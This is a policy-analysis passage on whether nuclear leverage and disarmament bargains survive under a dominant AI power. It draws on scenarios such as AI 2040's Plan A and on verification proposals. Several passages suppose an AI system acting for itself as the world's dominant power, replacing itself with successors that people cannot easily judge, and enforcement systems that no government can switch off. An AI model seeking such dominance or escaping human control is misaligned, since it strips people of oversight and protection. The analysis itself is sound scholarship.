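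On the way to such a monopoly, small states may gain new leverage. AI-driven science could let a poor country build terrible weapons to protect its independence or extract concessions. If the only defense were to live in bunkers or implant experimental medical devices in everyone, the stronger country's voters would probably prefer to stop the small country first. Some writers who expect AI-based dominance therefore also expect preventive interventions. The Bush administration reasoned much the same way about Iraq, but a dominant AI power would have better intelligence and fewer rivals to object.

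A dominant AI power might still face outside limits, depending on what it values. Vetoes and trade embargoes matter less to a country that can produce everything it needs. Threats to allies would still constrain a government that cared about them, unless its defenses protected them too. An AI system acting for itself might have no allies.

### Cheaper weapons and more hands

In each of the four countries, Washington knew which government to threaten and roughly what to look for. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment explains why in an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Only two isotopes are suitable for the core of a bomb, and inspectors know how much of each is dangerous. Nobody can say how much *compute*, the processing power that AI runs on, makes an AI system dangerous, because data and training methods matter as well,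 though governments sometimes treat compute as a similar bottleneck. Private companies also make and own most of the hardware.

AI probably won't make nuclear weapons common. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, argues in the same publication that it will mainly help countries that already have data from past nuclear tests. A new nuclear state would still need fissile material. Biological weapons are more worrying because the barrier to making them is largely a lack of skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money in the 1990s, but its biological attacks failed, partly because it grew a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax. It then used nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people. An AI system could supply some of the expertise the cult lacked.

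Experts still disagree about whether AI could help anyone design a pathogen that causes a pandemic. Fearon notes that producing and spreading a biological agent at scale is a separate step, and one that is easier to detect. Hendrycks and his coauthors are more pessimistic. They argue that attackers have the advantage because a vaccine takes longer to develop than a disease takes to spread, and because power and water systems often run for years on software with known flaws. They also expect AI-assisted cyberattacks to be harder to trace.

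The more actors hold such a weapon, the more likely it is that at least one will use it, even if each is fairly cautious. If four governments each have a 1 percent chance of using it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 4 percent. If 1,000 groups each have a 0.1 percent chance, that chance is 63 percent. Disarming 99 percent of those groups would still leave ten, and the United States had a lower success rate with four countries.

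Most of these groups would have less leverage than North Korea, even if they were more dangerous, because an actor usually has to identify itself to collect a reward, and that gives the dominant power a target. A group that stays hidden is hard to reward or deter. Deterrence fails if the victim cannot tell who attacked. With three equally likely suspects, a victim that chose one at random would punish an innocent one two times out of three.

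Cooperation among strong states may therefore do more than bargaining with each holder of such weapons. Fearon compares this to the shared interest of the United States and the Soviet Union in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. But he expects it to be much harder with biological weapons, because the same research also produces medicines and few laboratories look suspicious from outside.

The outcomes in the table could coexist. A dominant AI power might still fear China's missiles after learning to stop North Korea's, while small groups acquired biological weapons that neither country could track. On present evidence, nuclear leverage is likely to survive where the arsenal is large and its owner has advanced AI, but its survival is much less certain elsewhere.

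| Case | What would bring it about | How far the 1991–2015 record applies |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage removed | Reliable strikes and defenses, including against smuggled weapons, or a dominant actor that does not mind the damage | Very little once it has happened, because the dominant power need not bargain. The years before it resemble earlier disputes over preventive war, except that the weaker side may strike first. |
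| Leverage kept by a few states | Arsenals stay hidden, and the most destructive weapons still need rare materials or large plants | Most closely. North Korea is the nearest match for a state that already has such weapons. Iraq, Libya and Iran are nearer to states still seeking them, though AI may make those states easier to attack. |
| Leverage spread among many | AI supplies the missing expertise, and attacks become hard to trace | Only in part. It helps with governments and organized groups that have something to lose and can keep a promise. It offers little on unknown groups, or on people who want destruction for its own sake. |

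## Could a dominant AI power make bargains that hold?

If weaker states keep some leverage, a dominant AI power will want them to give it up, and may prefer buying their weapons to attacking them. It could pay far more than the United States ever offered North Korea or Iran. But a state that disarmed would have even less chance than Libya had of resisting a power that broke its word.

### What the proposals offer

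The most detailed plan is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario the group presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under its Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. They open their data centers to inspection and publish nearly all AI research, and each keeps the means to destroy the other's AI chips if the deal breaks down. The plan compensates nuclear powers that cooperate and gives Russia a share of the new wealth. The scenario gives little detail on how all nine nuclear states would come to disarm, or on what would happen to one that refused.

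Some writers who expect one coalition or country to end up with a monopoly on force have proposed blunter terms. A nuclear state would dismantle its arsenal and let AI systems monitor its territory for forbidden weapons. In return, those systems would guarantee its sovereignty, and it might receive a somewhat larger share of resources than unarmed countries of its size. If it refused, the coalition would build defenses against its weapons or disable them by force, perhaps with bee-sized drones that cut the wires of every warhead at once. As exceptions to the guarantee, people would be free to leave any country, and the coalition might remove a few minor dictators if the whole UN Security Council agreed.

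Paying extra for an arsenal rewards countries for having built one and gives others a reason to build one before the deal. The coalition could limit that incentive by paying only for weapons that existed on some past date.

Because the coalition would use force against a state that refused its offer, the state has to weigh the risk of being betrayed after disarming against the risk of being attacked for refusing. Suppose the state values its independence at 100 and the coalition offers resources worth 20. By disarming, the state gets 120 if the coalition keeps its word and nothing if it does not. If the state refuses, it keeps its 100 unless an attack on its arsenal succeeds.

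| Chance that an attack would succeed | Chance that the coalition keeps its word | Value of disarming | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 96 | 90 | Disarm |
| 30% | 50% | 60 | 70 | Refuse |
| 90% | 20% | 24 | 10 | Disarm |

These invented numbers are based on the assumption that a stronger coalition is better at attacking but less believable when it promises restraint. The state refuses a moderately strong coalition but gives in to an overwhelming one, even though it sees an 80% chance of betrayal. Signing would then be poor evidence that the state trusts the coalition, and a state that signed on those terms would have a strong reason to hide a few warheads.

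When the chance of a successful attack is 30 percent, the coalition could win agreement either by raising its payment from 20 to over 40 or by raising the state's trust from 50 to 59 percent.

### Would the promise be easier to believe?

Pauly built his theory of assurance from nuclear cases. Karl Mueller cites it in a discussion of AI in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. He warns that promised rewards can be as hard to believe as threats, because governments can abandon peace agreements and cut off trade. Mueller does not go through Pauly's three reasons for mistrust, which are competing demands, multiple coercers and hidden wrongdoing. When applied to the disarmament proposals, these reasons support a mixed answer to whether such bargains would hold.

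A dominant AI power would probably make more demands than the United States did. The proposed terms cover nuclear and biological weapons, unmonitored AI, and any other weapons that new science makes possible. Nobody could list those future weapons in advance, so a state that met every condition this year might face a new one next year.

The exceptions to the sovereignty guarantee would add to the fear. North Korea's government forbids its people to leave and would see free emigration as a threat to its survival. A ruler who remembered Libya would also worry about the clause on dictators. Five of the Security Council's fifteen members abstained when it authorized force there in 2011. A unanimity rule would therefore have protected Qaddafi better than the actual rules did, but his safety would still have depended on other governments' votes.

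AI could help keep demands separate by drafting detailed conditions, checking each one, and ending the matching punishment as soon as the state complied. But the vague phrase "policies and practices" in Resolution 687, which did not result from a lack of drafting skill, let the United States keep up the pressure on Iraq for reasons other than weapons. A government that wants this freedom will not ask an AI to draft terms that remove it.

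The number of coercers depends on who is dominant. An AI system acting for itself would have no allies or legislature to restrain. A dominant country would have fewer partners to manage than the United States had over Iran, but its own government could still be divided. In the Libyan case, the officials most likely to wreck the deal were American.

A coalition is harder to trust. In *AI 2040*, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until both agree to a ban. In general, a training practice becomes illegal when "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" thinks it unsafe. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that agreements are supposed to replace such contests with rules, and that governments will hesitate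 to make their economies vulnerable to a rival without knowing how disputes would be settled.

In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the scenario's team replied that it would welcome a better procedure and that even a loose deal would be better than none. It added that the deal creates no central planner. That may reassure people who fear a world government, but it leaves a small state unsure whose promise to rely on. If Washington guaranteed the state's safety and Beijing later wanted to punish it, the two powers might settle the matter informally between themselves.

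AI would help most in detecting hidden wrongdoing. In the Libyan case, the coercers already knew most of what Libya had to confess, and better intelligence could make that normal. AI systems could compare satellite images, shipping records and purchases, and the dominant power could show a government the findings before asking it to confess.

*AI 2040* also describes a scenario in which lie detectors work reliably by 2037. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that a country has a secret weapons program, and a detector gives the right answer 95 percent of the time. If the country's leader denies having a program and passes, the estimate falls to 32 percent. In the earlier example of weapons inspections, it took four clean results to lower the estimate that much.

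A detector of this kind could have helped Saddam in 2002, though it would have shown only what he believed. A few Iraqi scientists had kept documents and equipment without orders, so a minister could have sincerely denied that Iraq still had any and been wrong. The weaker side could also ask the president of the dominant country to take the test. Passing would show that the president meant to keep the promise, but not whether the next president would.

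The same knowledge can frighten a target, because a power that can list every hidden warhead to make confession easier can also use the list to attack. In 2003 the Libyans could find such disclosures reassuring partly because they had no usable weapons to lose.

### Can AI make a promise last?

The 2015 agreement with Iran failed because a new president could end it by not signing a waiver. Some proposals would prevent this by giving enforcement to AI systems that no country could switch off. The systems would stop anyone from building superintelligence or other forbidden weapons, and stop the major powers from invading one another. They would keep doing so through any change of government, until an agreed condition was met.

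But Congress could have given Iran a more durable promise without AI, by repealing the sanctions and requiring a new law to restore them, and it was unwilling to do so. AI can carry out a commitment that a government has decided to make, but it does not make a divided government more willing to bind itself. It would also make the decision to commit harder, because governments usually want to be able to change a policy that goes wrong.

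Whether a bargain holds depends as much on who could release the enforcing systems from it as on how strong those systems are. One suggestion is to require all the major powers to consent to any release. This would protect them well from one another, but a small state that had given up its arsenal would no longer be one of them, so they could agree to change its terms without its consent.

Automatic enforcement would also make mistakes. If a system checked 190 countries every month and wrongly accused a compliant country in one check out of 1,000, it would make about two false accusations a year. A country that expected a false accusation to bring automatic punishment would have less reason to comply. Human review would bring back some of the political discretion that automation was supposed to remove.

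If an AI system were itself the dominant power, it would face no elections, but it might replace itself with better versions. The weaker side would then have to trust every successor to keep the first system's promises. This resembles the problem of trusting the next president, except that an AI system could differ from its predecessor much more than one president does from another. People would also find it hard to judge the intentions of a system much more intelligent than they are.

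Greater wealth would make it easier for the dominant power to keep paying promised aid. The AI Futures Project's model projects that world output will grow about 200-fold during the 2030s. If a country's output grew that much, aid that takes 1 percent of it today would take 0.005 percent. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls the economic projections overly optimistic but not crazy. Even tenfold growth would cut the share to 0.1 percent, so the dominant power would gain little by stopping the aid.

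A promise of restraint is different, because disarmament also makes a state easier to attack. Suppose a dominant country persuades the other eight nuclear states to disarm one after another. It would gain 3 units by breaking its promise to any disarmed state, perhaps by installing a friendlier government. It would lose 1 unit by using force, and 1 more in trust for each state that still had weapons, since those states would become harder to persuade.

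| States that still have nuclear weapons | Loss from breaking a promise | Gain | Does it pay to break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | No |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | Yes |

In this example, the dominant country behaves well while it has several arsenals left to remove. After that, every state that trusted it is exposed, including those that disarmed first. If these states foresee this, none will want to disarm.

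In the survey experiment, a record of kept agreements made China's promises more believable. Such a record is valuable to a dominant power only while it still needs something from others. The example leaves out other reasons to keep a promise, such as domestic opinion, trade or decency. These could be enough, and the United States has not conquered most of the weak countries it could defeat. But once the weaker side gave up its weapons, it would have to rely on the other side's character, which it did not have to do while it was armed.

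### Can either side check?

In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe ask why governments have managed to verify limits on some technologies and not others. Verification is easiest when inspectors can tell military uses from civilian ones and when inspections don't expose other secrets. Warships and military aircraft look different from civilian ships and aircraft. Nuclear technology has both civilian and military uses, but it is confined to a few kinds of dedicated plants, and an inspector at a power station learns little about a country's army.

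Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and inspections would expose sensitive information. The same software can plan deliveries or air strikes, and a company can quickly retrain a civilian model for military work. To find out what a system does, inspectors might need its code, its training data and details of how the government uses it, which would reveal commercial secrets and military weaknesses. For this reason, Vaynman and Volpe think an AI version of the IAEA would fail.

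Their alternative is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would try to make military AI recognizable rather than limit AI as a whole. Members could put hidden digital marks in military systems, run them on separate hardware, or require them to give reasons that people can check. Auditors would confirm these features were present. Countries outside the cartel would have to adopt the same standards to buy advanced military AI or receive security guarantees.

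Governments have separated weapons from similar technology before, sometimes by accident. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union launched long-range missiles and space rockets from similar sites. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in underground silos, where they were more likely to survive an attack, and kept the space rockets above ground, so anyone with a satellite could tell the two apart.

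Companies might cooperate because they want government contracts or fear exclusion. The American chemical industry supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because staying outside it could have cost its members $600 million a year in sales.

Vaynman and Volpe designed the cartel for a world in which no country gains a decisive lead. They write that a single dominant actor would probably fail to enforce rules because AI development is too widespread. They also write that cooperation becomes impossible if cheating could bring a massive advantage. Their proposal could help prevent dominance, but it would be less useful once a country had become dominant. The cartel would also have stricter rules for outsiders than for members, so a weak state might see it as another club that disarms others.

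Marking military systems could still help the weaker side, which also has something to verify. Inspectors looked for weapons in Iraq and Libya, but neither country could inspect American war plans. If a dominant AI power had to keep its military AI separate and visible, a disarmed state might notice preparations for an attack. The warning would be of little use to a state without weapons or allies, and the dominant power might also harm it with unmarked civilian systems.

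*AI 2040* tries a different way around the dead zone, through research transparency. Inspectors cannot steal algorithms that everyone has already published. Chips are also easier to count than software. In Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, each side can be confident that at least 98.5 percent of the other's chips are in inspected sites.

Hiding 1.5 percent of the chips would not help a rival much in a race, because the inspected sites would have about 66 times as much computing power. But if the danger is a biological weapon, the number of hidden chips matters more than their share. In the scenario, the United States alone is allowed the equivalent of 5 billion H100s, a powerful AI chip from the early 2020s, in 2032. A country that hid 1.5 percent of that total would have the equivalent of 75 million. Chip inspections could therefore stop a rival from catching up but fail to stop a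 small group from gaining the power to threaten a catastrophe.

Knowing where the chips are does not show how they are used. Plan A would let governments read most of the traffic to and from AI systems. According to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, the standard proposal allows the equivalent of 100,000 H100s for fully private use, compared with 100 billion without that protection. If businesses, politicians and armies all depended on AI, this monitoring would expose the secrets that Vaynman and Volpe think governments will refuse to share. The scenario's team says the plan would still work with much more private use.

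An AI inspector might ease this problem. It could examine a laboratory's files inside a sealed computer and report only whether the laboratory had broken a rule. Unlike a human inspector, it could then erase what it had read. This would meet Vaynman and Volpe's condition about secrets if both sides trusted the inspector, but trust is hard when one side knows far more about AI. American intelligence used UN inspectors in Iraq as cover for spying, which shows how easily such trust can fail. A weak state would want its own experts or a neutral country's to build part of the system, but even then it might miss a hidden instruction.

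Monitoring with AI should work better on nuclear weapons than on AI itself, because a bomb still needs fissile material. Biology is closer to the dead zone, since the same AI model could serve drug research or weapons work. A dominant AI power might therefore be able to verify the end of a nuclear program and then make more intrusive demands about biology.

### What could protect the weaker side?

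Two sides can limit the damage from a broken promise by exchanging small concessions in stages. If each side gives up a tenth of what it has promised at a time, neither can lose more than a tenth before it notices cheating. Mueller similarly thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well.

Trading concessions in stages might have helped most in Iraq. If Iraq had regained part of its oil exports in 1994 in return for giving up the last of its highly enriched uranium, Saddam would have seen that compliance brought rewards while inspectors were still investigating his biological program. He might have kept hiding that program, but his advisers could no longer have argued that disarming brought nothing.

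The method works less well near the end. A country that goes from 60 warheads to 50 is about as safe as before, but one that goes from five to none may lose its protection altogether. Leaving every step reversible is also a problem. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that if Plan A collapsed, the race to superintelligence that followed would be much faster and more dangerous than if nobody had tried the plan. The Agreed Framework had the same weakness on a smaller scale, because the fuel rods stayed at Yongbyon. Shipping them abroad would have fixed this, but North Korea would have lost its best way to respond if the United States broke a promise.

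A weaker state could instead keep a few weapons permanently. In Hanoi in 2019, the United States could have accepted a small North Korean arsenal in return for closing Yongbyon and inspecting the other enrichment plants. North Korea would not have had to trust an American promise of safety, and its arsenal might have stayed much smaller than it is now. South Korea and Japan would have had to live with the remaining threat, and Kim might still have refused inspections outside Yongbyon.

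AI would make it harder to agree on how many weapons are enough. An attacker that destroys each hidden warhead 99 percent of the time has a 55 percent chance of destroying an entire arsenal of 60, as in the earlier table, but a 90 percent chance of destroying an arsenal of ten. If the success rate per warhead rose to 99.9 percent, the weaker state would need about 600 warheads to keep the attacker's chance at 55 percent. A fixed limit that was high enough when both sides signed could be too low a few years later.

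The dominant power could leave itself vulnerable in some other way. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects, and Plan A would make a similar threat part of an agreement. Under Plan A, as Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe it in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each rival would hold kill switches for the other's computing power, and some data centers would be in third countries. A weak state with such a switch could punish a broken promise without killing anyone.

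Mueller doubts that this would be easy to arrange, because the American AI industry is large, has many backups and belongs mostly to private companies. The switch might also serve other purposes. *Is it Actually a Deal?* describes a China that depends less on AI chips than the United States does, and so might gain by destroying both countries' supplies. A poor state would have even less to lose, and it could use the switch for extortion. Not everyone would agree on when to use the switch, either. Experts might argue for months over whether an AI project had become dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch.

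Outside guarantors are another possibility. Iran hoped in 2015 that European governments would restrain the United States, but they had no means of doing so. A stronger guarantee might have been a fund, paid for in advance, that compensated companies if the United States restored sanctions while inspectors still found Iran in compliance. With such a fund, companies would not have needed four safe years to recover their investment, and Iran would have gained more while the deal lasted. It would not have stopped President Trump from leaving the deal, and Congress would very likely have refused to pay for it.

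The fund would also have needed a bank that American sanctions could not reach. Finding one would have been difficult in 2018, and under a dominant AI power there might be none. Guarantees make more sense within a coalition whose members can restrain one another. Mueller suggests that even a coalition without China might reassure Beijing somewhat if American allies could moderate American use of AI.

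The remaining option is to give weaker states some control over the enforcing system. Russia and China had some control over the use of force in Libya in 2011 because either could have vetoed the Security Council resolution authorizing it, but neither did. They soon objected that NATO was trying to overthrow Qaddafi, but the authorization had no end date, and the United States could have vetoed any attempt to cancel it. If the authorization had expired after 90 days unless renewed, Russia or China could have ended the legal basis for the bombing in June by vetoing renewal, two months before the rebels took Tripoli. But NATO might have kept bombing without authorization, and if it had stopped, Qaddafi's forces might have attacked the rebel cities again.

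A leading country will sometimes accept this kind of limit. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* describes how the United States set up the first global satellite network in the 1960s. To get a quick agreement on favorable terms, it promised to negotiate a permanent one later. Under the permanent terms, which took effect in 1973, an American company lost its role as manager and the United States could hold no more than 40 percent of the votes. But the United States had a continuing reason to keep the other members satisfied, because an international telephone network needs partners in other countries.

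A dominant AI power might not need partners in this way. Dave Friedman argues similarly about Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a common danger does not settle who keeps the lead, who inspects whom and who gets the gains. The weaker Intelsat members could wait for better terms because the United States still needed them. Before giving up any weapons, states whose arsenals are losing value would do better to secure voting rights that nobody can change without their consent.
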